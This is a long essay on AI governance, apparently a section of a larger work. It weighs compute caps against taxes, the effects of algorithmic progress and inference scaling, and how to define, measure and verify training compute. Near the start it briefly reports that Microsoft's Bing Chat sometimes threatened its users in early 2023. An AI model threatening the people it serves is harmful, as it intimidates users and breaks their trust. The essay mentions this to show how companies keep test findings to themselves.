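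Developers know some things that officials don't, such as how their models behaved in testing, but they may keep these to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents may help somebody sue them. This knowledge is scattered too, but the market does not reveal it. The canner who found that he could save tin for $33 a kilo helped everyone else adjust by acting on what he knew, while a company that discovers a danger may profit from keeping it secret.

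### When a mistake is permanent

How a lawmaker should deal with ignorance also depends on whether people can correct a mistake. If they can, trying something is often the easiest way to learn about it, but otherwise it may be better to learn some other way first. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose large training runs will bring $10 billion a year in benefits for 20 years if they are safe, but there is a 5% chance that they will instead cause a catastrophe in the first year that costs $3,000 billion. If a legislature had to decide once and for all, it should let the runs go ahead, because the expected gain in billions of dollars is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 3,000 = 40, compared with nothing under a permanent ban.

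Now suppose that three years of research on smaller models would show whether the danger is real. A three-year pause gives up $30 billion of benefits if the runs are safe, and avoids the catastrophe if they are not. Its expected gain is 0.95 × 170, or about $162 billion. The pause is much better than going ahead, even though going ahead is better than a permanent ban.

This result depends on the harm being permanent. If the worst outcome were a $50 billion accident, after which the legislature could stop the runs, going ahead at once would be worth about $188 billion, more than the pause. The result also depends on the three years of research teaching people something. If the research taught them nothing, the pause would only postpone the gamble, and its expected gain would fall to $11.5 billion. A supporter of a temporary cap therefore has to explain how anyone will learn about the dangers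 of large models while the law forbids training them. Experiments on models below the cap may help, but a critic who believes that only large models can reveal these dangers will expect little from such experiments.

Waiting for visible harm is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before exploding on its tenth in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. If a flight has a one in 50 chance of ending in disaster, nine flights in a row will still succeed about 83% of the time.

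Even when a catastrophe would be irreversible, lawmakers must still estimate how likely it is. In the example, the chance must exceed about 1% for the informative pause to be better than going ahead. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, a legislature cannot know whether the chance is above or below 1%, but it then has no better grounds for assuming that the chance is below 1% than above it.

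Delay can also do permanent harm. If a large model would have led to a new treatment, some people whom the treatment would have saved will die during the pause. Marinho makes the same complaint about the Food and Drug Administration. In the example, these deaths are included in the $30 billion lost by pausing. A legislature that thought the loss was much larger would have to believe the danger was also larger before it chose to wait.

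### Limits on what developers do and on how they do it

How much a lawmaker needs to know about a threshold depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

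Casper and colleagues argue that a limited understanding of the risks can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules. Governments could, for example, require developers to register their most advanced models, commission outside risk assessments, and report serious incidents.

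A compute cap could count as either a process rule or a substantive one under Casper and colleagues' definition. It limits how developers work, because it restricts one input and leaves them free to build whatever they can with the rest. But Casper and colleagues want process rules early because such rules produce evidence, and they add that these rules usually burden developers much less than substantive ones. A cap by itself produces no evidence about large models and can force a developer to abandon a whole project, so it is closer to the ban on an ingredient.

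If lawmakers set a threshold ten times too low and crossing it only requires registering the model with the government, some companies will file unnecessary paperwork. If crossing it is a crime, they will give up harmless research. A threshold that is good enough for registration can therefore be reckless to use for a ban. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but this does little to show that 10²⁵ is the right place for a prohibition.

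Casper and colleagues, who do not argue for a cap, say that a rule preventing companies from deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that the government could change over time. They accept that compute is often a poor proxy for risk, but add that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until public agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

Their argument is still a problem for a critic who rejects every rule on the grounds that nobody knows enough, because that critic ought to welcome rules that would supply some of the missing knowledge. Lawmakers would learn about some of the dangers from developers' reports, and they would see more of the benefits because large runs would continue. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe will object to letting large runs continue while lawmakers learn, because the evidence may arrive too late.

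### A limit or a price

A government that wanted developers to use less compute could tax each operation instead of capping the total. A laboratory with an unusually promising project could then pay the tax and go ahead, and no official would have to judge the project. This sounds closer to what Hayek had in mind, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that planners in principle need exactly the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity.

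Weitzman imagined a planner who wants more of something good, such as clean air, and can either order a quantity of it or set a price and let producers respond. For AI, the good thing would be restraint, meaning compute that developers could have used but did not. The benefit of restraint is less danger, and its cost is the value of the work that developers give up. Each further unit of restraint adds less benefit and more cost than the one before, so the best amount is where the next unit would add equal benefit and cost. If the government knew the benefit and cost of each unit, it could require that amount or set the tax that led to it, with the same result.

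In practice the government does not know the cost curve. Weitzman cites Hayek and adds that even the engineers closest to production could not say beforehand which method would be cheapest. Producers find out by trying, after the rule is in force. A limit keeps the amount of restraint the same whatever it turns out to cost, while a tax leads developers to restrain themselves less if restraint proves expensive and more if it proves cheap.

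Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = s²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the expected gain from using the price instead of the limit, when the government has set each as well as it can. A negative Δ means that the limit is better.
- s² is the variance of marginal cost, which is the average squared error in the government's estimate of what one more unit of restraint costs.
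- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve. It is negative, because each further unit of restraint adds less benefit.
- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve. It is positive, because each further unit costs more.

When s² = 1 and C″ = 1, the limit is better if B″ = −3, because Δ = (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, but the price is better if B″ = −0.5, because Δ = (−0.5 + 1)/2 = +0.25.

To see where these numbers come from, suppose that the next unit of restraint costs one more than the government expected. Under the tax, developers cut their restraint by one unit. The expected costs and benefits of that unit cancel, because the government set the tax where the two were equal. That leaves a saving of 0.5, because developers avoided some of the unexpected cost, and a loss, because protection becomes more valuable as there is less of it. With B″ = −3 the loss is 1.5, so the net effect is −1. With B″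 = −0.5 the loss is 0.25, so the net effect is +0.25.

A limit is better where a small shortfall would do great harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some planes is inefficient, because some airlines can spare them more easily than others, but it is better than offering a price and hoping that enough planes turn up. For climate change, by contrast, Weitzman (2018) reports in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that economists who applied his model strongly favour a tax. The damage comes from carbon dioxide that has built up over a long time, so slightly higher or lower emissions in any five or ten years make little difference.

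Supporters of a compute cap often think of AI as more like the rescue, with a point beyond which disaster follows. If everyone knew the point was at 10²⁷ operations, the marginal benefit curve would be very steep there and the limit would clearly be the better choice. But if the point might be anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹, each further restraint lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, so the expected curve is much flatter. Supporters therefore need to do more than claim that such a point exists.

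The formula assumes that the government's errors about costs are unrelated to its errors about benefits. In AI they may well go together, because a method that makes large models unexpectedly useful may also make them unexpectedly dangerous. Developers would then pay the tax and train larger models just when restraint mattered most, which strengthens the case for a cap. Weitzman corrects for this by subtracting the covariance of the two errors, divided by C″, from Δ. With B″ = −0.5 and a covariance of 0.5, Δ falls from +0.25 to −0.25, so the cap becomes the better choice.

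The model makes other assumptions that fit AI less well. It treats both marginal curves as straight lines near the target, which is reasonable only if the errors are small. It leaves out enforcement and politics, and in its simplest form it has a single producer. When there are many producers with different costs, a price does better because those with lower costs then produce more. A compute cap also limits the size of each training run, not total compute, so thirty laboratories could each train a model just below the cap. The comparison works best if the danger depends mainly on the largest model anyone trains.

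The model also doesn't supply the curves. A legislator has to estimate B″ from what experts believe about the danger, and C″ from the value of work that nobody has done. Weitzman thought that ignorance of the slopes was a reason to prefer quantities, because a price can turn out much worse than a quantity. If B″ stays at −0.5 but C″ is 0.1 instead of 1, Δ falls from +0.25 to −20, because developers then respond very strongly to a small error in the tax. If C″ is 10, Δ is only about +0.05. A legislator who has decided to restrain compute, and knows little about either curve, therefore has some reason to choose a cap over a tax. Weitzman expressly left aside the question of whether to restrain it at all.

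## Can the limit stay fixed while AI methods improve?

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective as AI methods improve. A village can keep the same speed limit because a car at 50 kilometres an hour hits a child about as hard as it did thirty years ago, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. By the third year of a cap of 10²⁵ operations, a model that complies with it may be as capable as one that would have exceeded it in the first year. To keep preventing the same abilities, lawmakers have to keep lowering the cap, which requires knowing how quickly methods improve.

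### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. One common estimate, about 3x, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The paper also warns that progress could speed up if AI systems take over part of the research.

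Epoch AI has since put the rate at about 6x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how researchers can check such estimates directly. It compares models that were once at the frontier with later ones that reached the same estimated capability using less compute. It also holds compute fixed and measures how much capability increases over time.

Estimates of catch-up progress are much higher, from 16x to 60x a year. They apply to developers who follow the leaders and can therefore copy known methods and train on the answers of stronger models. Catch-up progress matters most for a cap, because lawmakers want to know how cheaply somebody could later build the model they set out to prevent. But a cap that binds everyone would also leave followers without new, stronger models to learn from, so catch-up would probably slow.

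*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that there is a single rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7x a year. The newer paper estimates roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.3x a year, and attributes most of it to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This contributed a factor of about 350, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They also found a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6.

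The gains also depended on the size of the run. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the paper finds that a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20x gain, less than the 32x expected from cheaper hardware under Moore's law. A cap would keep developers from the larger runs where new methods might help most, so past rates of improvement may overstate how fast the cap would loosen.

If one invention produced most of a decade's progress, the average yearly rate is a poor guide to next year's. That rate might be 1.5x, or 50x if someone finds a successor to the transformer. Hayek's claim about discovery applies here because a forecaster who knew what the successor was would already have invented it.

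### A cap of 10²⁵ after three years

If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a cap that starts at *C* has to fall to *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years to keep preventing the same capability. The table shows the result for a cap of 10²⁵ operations after three years. The third column gives the number of chips that would reach the lowered cap in 30 days if each sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column assumes lawmakers leave the cap unchanged, and gives the compute that a run at the cap after three years would have needed with the first year's methods.

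| Yearly improvement | Cap that holds capability constant | Chips to reach it in 30 days | First-year equivalent of a 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7 × 10²³ | 286 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10²² | 36 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 | 4.1 × 10²⁸ |

Initially, reaching the limit in 30 days takes more than 7,700 chips, so it applies only to large companies and perhaps a few governments. If AI methods improve 6x a year and the limit is lowered to match, after three years it would also apply to any university department with a few dozen chips. If they improve 60x a year, a single chip would pass the lowered limit in about 26 hours after the same three years. A legislature that wanted to hold capability constant could therefore threaten graduate students with prison, and it would need inspectors in far more places.

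The first and last rows of the table also differ by a factor of about 150. A legislator setting a cap for three years from now has to pick a number somewhere in that range. A cap that is too high permits the model it was supposed to prevent, while one that is too low forbids a great deal of research that nobody had thought dangerous.

Keeping the limit fixed is more defensible than the table suggests, at least for a legislature that mainly wants time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. If methods also improve by 3x a year, the combined gain is 15x a year, or 3,375x over three years. A fixed cap removes the growth in compute, leaving a 27x gain from better methods over the same period. This would slow developers a great deal without stopping them, and lawmakers could use the delay for the research on smaller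 models that makes a pause worthwhile. But it would not satisfy someone who believes that any model above the original limit is likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Gains outside pre-training

The table is based on the assumption that developers put their compute into training. Until recently, most of that compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer rewards its successes. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce the answers of a stronger or slower one. A finished model can also use more inference compute (the computation it performs when given a task) by reasoning for longer or trying many solutions.

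A training cap can cover reinforcement learning and distillation if the law defines training broadly enough, but it cannot limit inference, which happens after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites work suggesting that ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. With 10,000 times more inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A training cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow the smaller model and forbid the larger one.

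The extra computation costs money for every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. That is too much for casual use by millions of customers, but very little for somebody who needs one answer about how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Ord thinks inference scaling may increase this kind of misuse. He also notes that it helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer, and that performance often stops improving after the computation has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold.

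Distillation can train a model to produce these computationally intensive answers with little computation. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which started with an untrained network. The program used the network to guide a search through thousands of possible positions before each move, and this produced much stronger play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the full program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The final network reached 3,055 without search.

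When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had demonstrably done the same with a language model, and he was unsure it would work. If it did, a developer could keep improving a model through many short rounds. A cap would restrict this only if the law counted the computation from every round together, including what was used to generate the training data.

Existing law is less clear than it should be about whether it does so. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which Ord takes to include inference that developers use during training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thought that the threshold might miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless officials read those words quite broadly. A new statute could settle the matter by listing what counts, but its drafters would have to anticipate methods that nobody has used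 yet. The Audio Home Recording Act failed in this way when people began copying music to hard drives.

Caputo also worries that AI development will become harder to predict. When developers improved models by pre-training larger ones, officials could roughly predict a model's abilities from its training inputs, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. If other methods become more important, more companies may reach the frontier, and in more ways. Caputo expects rules written for the old methods to become either ineffective or overbearing.

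Ord draws the milder conclusion that thresholds should be adjusted but kept. He thinks the most capable models will still tend to use the most compute, since inference scaling improves large models as well as small ones. He suggests, among other options, covering every system above 10²⁶ operations of pre-training, and systems above some lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if developers have trained them further for heavy use of inference. He admits that this would make the line less clear. That would matter more under a criminal prohibition than under reporting duties, because a developer would have to know how much training for long reasoning is too much.

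The Ban Act has a similar weakness. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause. Suppose a laboratory stops training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below the limit, and then gets the ability it wanted by running the model for longer. A prosecutor might call that circumvention. If the final statute kept "circumvent" without defining it, developers could no longer be sure that staying below the limit would keep them out of prison.

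### Four ways to revise a cap

The legislature could write a schedule into the statute that divides the cap by three every January. Nobody would have discretion once the law had passed, and a company would know today what it may train in four years. But the legislature would have to predict the rate of progress, and its error would compound. If methods improved 6x a year, the scheduled cap would be eight times too high after three years and 32 times too high after five. If they improved only 2x a year, it would be more than three times too low after three years.

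Lawmakers could avoid the forecast by tying the cap to a measurement, as many governments tie pensions to consumer prices. Each year a statistical office would find the least compute anyone had used to match a chosen reference model, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does for past models. The office would have some discretion because it would choose the tests, and it could count only the methods it knew about. Laboratories already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and this rule would give them another, because publishing an efficient method would lower everyone's cap.

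**Amendment by the legislature.** Legislators could keep the number fixed until they voted to change it. They would still need an estimate of progress, but they could base it on what had happened since the last vote. Hayek would have objected least to this method, since the legislature would be replacing one general rule with another. Its main fault is slowness. A two-year delay loosens the cap by a factor of nine if methods improve 3x a year, and by a factor of 36 if they improve 6x. Slowness did little harm to the 14-day rule for embryo research while no laboratory could reach the limit, but a compute cap becomes less effective every month.

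A law can let an agency change the limit as AI methods improve. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to update the criteria for systemic risk as the technology changes. The Commission can amend the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also decide that a particular model has such capabilities whatever its training compute. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission has a small staff and needs a threshold to help it choose which models to examine. President Biden's executive order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced it.

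An agency can act faster than a legislature and employ people who understand the evidence. It needs to know how little compute now produces the abilities that worry the legislature, but not which laboratory has the most valuable plans. Its officials will often know the laboratories' plans anyway. If they learn that one company is about to start a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and lower the cap to 7 × 10²⁴ the week before, they have in effect given that company an order. A statute could prevent this by fixing the dates of review, stating the criterion for a change, and applying each new cap only to runs that begin at least six months later. A court could then check the agency's reasons without deciding how large a model can safely be.

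The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives an agency less power than this. The bill's threshold determines which developers must take part in a federal testing programme. The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which normally needs both houses and the President's signature. So the Secretary could not change the threshold alone to target a known firm. The procedure is about as slow as an ordinary amendment, although Congress would have a proposal and some evidence to consider. The bill also requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including ways to account for better algorithms, and to update it at least once a year.

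The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If methods improved 3x a year, they would by then have improved almost 2,200-fold, so the threshold would be badly out of date long before the programme lapsed. A cap would need to expire much sooner. If lawmakers were willing to let it loosen tenfold before reviewing it, it should expire after about 25 months at 3x a year, 15 months at 6x, or ten months at 16x.

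Expiry demands the least foresight, because the legislature only has to decide how long to trust its first guess. It also gives power to whoever can block a renewal. A divided Congress will leave an ordinary cap in force, even as better methods slowly loosen it, but will let an expiring one lapse. That will please people who hold the presumption for experiment but not those who fear an irreversible disaster. A cap that lasts only ten months also revives the doubt about whether a short pause is a general rule.

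A cap combining several of these approaches would need less foresight than a schedule and leave officials less freedom than an open-ended power to amend. Congress could fix the number for five years and let an agency revise it once a year, with notice, by applying a published criterion to measurements of past progress. The agency would still sometimes misjudge how efficient AI methods had become in general, but it could set and correct the number without ranking anyone's projects.

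### The comparison with monetary rules

Economists have argued for decades about whether a fixed rule can work when the effect of the quantity it controls keeps changing. In 1960, Milton Friedman proposed that the US central bank should increase the stock of money by a fixed percentage every year, somewhere between 3 and 5%, whatever was happening in the economy. He thought its officials knew too little to do better. Their decisions took effect after long and variable delays, so a measure meant to end a recession might take effect during a boom.

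The rule depends on the identity *MV* = *PY*. Here *M* is the stock of money, *V* is its velocity, or how often people spend each dollar in a year, *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. If output grows by 3% a year and velocity does not change, money growth of 3% keeps prices stable. If velocity unexpectedly falls by 5%, total spending shrinks by about 2% despite the same money growth.

A compute cap has the same structure. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and the law controls only the compute. Efficiency corresponds to velocity, and a schedule that divides the cap by three every year is a kind of Friedman rule. It works if efficiency grows at a steady, predictable rate.

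Velocity seemed predictable until the 1980s. For about thirty years the velocity of M1, a measure of money that includes cash and current accounts, had risen in the United States by roughly 3% a year. Then inflation and interest rates fell, banks began to offer interest on current accounts nationwide, and velocity dropped as people held more money in them. In 1986 M1 grew by about 15% while consumer prices rose by only about 2%, and the following year the Federal Reserve stopped setting a target for it. Friedman preferred a broader measure of money, which remained useful until the early 1990s. These failures came from errors of several percentage points a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of two even excluding catch-up, so a fixed schedule for compute would start with much greater uncertainty.

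Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Compute was a good guide to capability while developers were free to raise capability by buying more compute. A cap would give them a strong reason to raise capability in other ways. They have already begun to do so because pre-training was becoming expensive and good data scarce, and a legal limit would push more of their researchers towards efficiency and inference. The rates in the table come from a period with no cap, so they may be too low. They may also be too high, for the reasons given earlier about scale and the loss of stronger models to copy, and nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

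There is still a case for a rule that officials cannot easily change. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that even a government with good intentions and good information can do better by binding itself. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know the government will want to protect any houses that exist, so they build, and it pays for the dams. A compute cap can encourage the same behaviour. If a company expects Congress to raise the cap rather than let a $50 billion data centre stand half idle, it will build the data centre, and Congress may then decide that raising the cap is better. A government that wants companies to believe its limit has to make the limit hard to raise, even though this also makes mistakes harder to correct.

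Hayek was less confident than Friedman in a mechanical rule. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he agreed that monetary policy should be as predictable as possible, but he was not sure that any automatic mechanism would achieve this better than officials could. In 1976 he objected to a legal limit on the growth of money because he feared that when people learned the limit was near, they would all want cash at once, just when the bank could no longer supply it. Britain had some experience of this under an act of 1844, which restricted the Bank of England's issue of notes. The government had to authorise the Bank to exceed the limit in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866.

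That objection does not apply to compute, because a laboratory that reaches the cap stops training without causing panic at other laboratories. Hayek's tolerance for some monetary discretion does not apply either. He thought discretion less objectionable in monetary policy because a central bank that changes the money supply does not necessarily coerce anyone. An agency that lowers a compute cap criminalises training that was previously lawful, and Hayek wanted officials to have the least discretion when they coerce people.

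The comparison fails most seriously because an AI regulator would lack the feedback a central bank gets. After money targets broke down, many central banks adopted inflation targets. The government or legislature sets a goal, often 2%, the bank adjusts its policy as it sees fit, and monthly price figures show the result. A legislature could try to copy this by setting an acceptable level of danger and letting an agency move the cap to match. But no monthly figure shows how close AI developers have come to a catastrophe. If a central bank misjudges velocity, the mistake shows up in prices within a year or two, and the bank can change course. An agency that set the cap too high might see nothing wrong until someone had already trained the model the cap was meant to prevent.

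## How much judgement does enforcement need?

A compute cap works only if somebody checks whether laboratories obey it. Enforcing a speed limit takes little judgement, because a camera records the car's speed and the court needs only that reading. A critic can accept that a compute cap is also a general rule and still expect officials to end up running AI projects when they enforce it.

Here is an invented case where that might happen. In January a country announces that from July nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, except for safety research. In August a laboratory uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations to run an old model that writes practice problems for a new one. In September it trains the new model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A prosecutor adds the two figures, gets 1.1 × 10²⁵, and charges the laboratory with breaking the cap. The laboratory answers that writing problems is not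 training, and that much of the work was safety research anyway.

Before anyone reaches a verdict, officials and judges have to:

- measure how many operations the laboratory used;
- classify the work, for example as training or inference;
- decide whether an exemption covers it;
- decide whom to punish, and how severely.

Some enforcement is fact-finding, establishing whether someone has done what a rule forbids without judging whether the project is worthwhile. Hayek's argument has little force against fact-finding. It applies to steering, in which officials repeatedly decide which projects may go ahead, how far and for what purpose.

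### Counting operations

The European Union has already had to define training compute, because its AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble counts every activity meant to improve a model's abilities before release, including pre-training, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that turn this into instructions for developers of general-purpose models. The practice problems would count under those guidelines, so the laboratory would be over the threshold. A test that only checks what the finished model can do would not count under the preamble's wording, because it does not improve the model.

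The guidelines let developers estimate the total in two ways. One starts from the hardware and multiplies chips, speed and time, as in the earlier examples. The other starts from the model. For most language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. Two of the six produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

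6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the laboratory used 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they averaged half that speed, the hardware method gives the same answer after about ten and a half days.

The two answers will differ a little, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin is acceptable for a duty to notify the Commission, but it would be a serious gap under a criminal prohibition, since a developer who estimated 8 × 10²⁴ might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. To be sure of staying within the law, the developer would have to stop at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁴. Lawmakers could remove most of this doubt by naming one method and applying the cap to its result. Many countries similarly subtract a few kilometres an hour from speed camera readings.

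Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This threshold is as arbitrary as the 14-day limit on embryo research, but an inspector can apply it without judging whether the changes were a good idea.

A more accurate measure of what a group of chips can train would include how fast they move data in and out of memory and between one another. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recommend such measures only for secondary checks, because the measures are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. For the trigger, they prefer a cruder number that everybody can compute.

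Somebody still has to obtain the laboratory's records and decide whether to believe them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and the claims it covers include the size of a developer's training and inference resources. Much verification research looks for technical tools that would confirm such claims without exposing trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for these tools. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading laboratories, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

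Such an inspector would learn far more than the number of operations, including which projects excited the staff and which customers were unhappy. This is a heavy intrusion, but she would be steering the company only if she were allowed to do more with that knowledge than report a breach. If she can only report breaches, it doesn't matter that she could never learn enough to run the company.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

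In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), beginning at the end of March 1976. The rule was very simple, because applying it did not require anyone to judge what a weapon was for or whether a test was worth doing. Yet the two governments argued about compliance for more than a decade.

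Neither could measure the other's explosions directly. American scientists recorded the seismic waves from Soviet tests and worked backwards to the yield, using a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rocks at the test site. The Americans knew *a* best for their own site in Nevada, where the hot rock deep underground absorbs a good deal of the signal. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion looks larger from a distance. If *a* is too low by 0.2, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A lawful test of 150 kilotons then looks like one of 277.

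In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the recordings were consistent with the limit. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange geological data, which would have helped, but only after ratification. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site with instruments placed close by. A new protocol then allowed such measurements for the larger tests, and the treaty was ratified in 1990 and came into force that December.

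The quarrel was about facts throughout. The treaty avoided steering because neither government had to know what the other hoped to learn from its tests, but it failed to settle who was complying. Uncertain measurements also leave room for politics, because officials who distrust the other side can choose the more alarming estimate. A compute cap inside one country should produce fewer quarrels of this kind, since an inspector can read the laboratory's own logs. A cap between countries that keep inspectors out would be harder to verify than the limit on bomb tests, because an explosion shakes the ground, while a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers.

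The negotiators also had to deal with peaceful explosions, which both countries then hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals. A general exemption would have required someone to judge whether a blast was really peaceful. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion, so the limit did not depend on the explosion's purpose.

### Training or inference?

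A cap on training leaves inference unrestricted, so officials have to tell the two apart. Which one a machine is doing is usually a matter of fact, because training changes the model's parameters and inference does not. The distinction is harder to draw when the output of inference is used for training, as with the laboratory's practice problems.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has to draw this line in *How to pace the US frontier* because it proposes rules about how companies divide their compute. It would begin with a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to answer requests from outside customers. Later, they might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for anything else.

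Auditors would enforce these minimum shares from inside the companies, with access like that of a privileged employee. They would check that the compute a company claims to use for customers really serves them. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers type. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

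An auditor can answer all these questions, such as whether the requests came from outside and whether the company later trained on the answers, without judging what anything is worth. The European wording depends on whether an activity was meant to improve the model, which is also a question of fact. Courts regularly infer intent from people's emails and conduct, and finding out why the laboratory wrote 50 million algebra problems does not require deciding whether the world needed a model that is better at algebra.

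The AI Futures Project concedes that its pause would not stop people from finding cheaper ways to run the models they already have. To prevent this, a legislature would have to restrict research itself, which needs much more judgement.

### Safety research or capabilities research?

Few supporters of a pause want to stop research on making AI safer, so most proposals exempt it, which gives inspectors more to check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several rules for slowing down a leading laboratory and lists what inspectors would have to verify under each. If all compute must serve customers, they need only check that none of it trains or improves models. If the compute released by a pause goes to safety research, they must also check that "safety compute does safety research".

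The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find that very difficult. Companies understand their own research better than any regulator does, and most of it probably contributes to both safety and capabilities. For example, developers first trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make the models behave as people wanted, and the same technique made chatbots good enough to sell.

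An official who had to approve each project as safety research would be directing the laboratory's research, because he would decide, project by project, what it could do with its chips. He would also have to guess what the researchers were going to find, and Hayek said that nobody knows that kind of fact until somebody looks.

The AI Futures Project would have auditors enforce publication instead. Suppose a company could spend $40 million of its safety compute on finding a cheaper way to train models. The method would be worth $100 million to the company if it stayed secret, but only $20 million if every rival got it at the same time. If the company could keep the method secret, it would be tempted to call the project safety research. Having to publish the code and results would turn the project into a $20 million loss, so the company would have no reason to mislabel it. The auditor would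 then only have to check that the company published everything.

This is an ingenious answer to the knowledge problem. The company knows which of its projects would mainly help it build stronger models, and the rule gives it a reason to keep those projects out of its safety allocation, so the auditor doesn't need to be told which they are.

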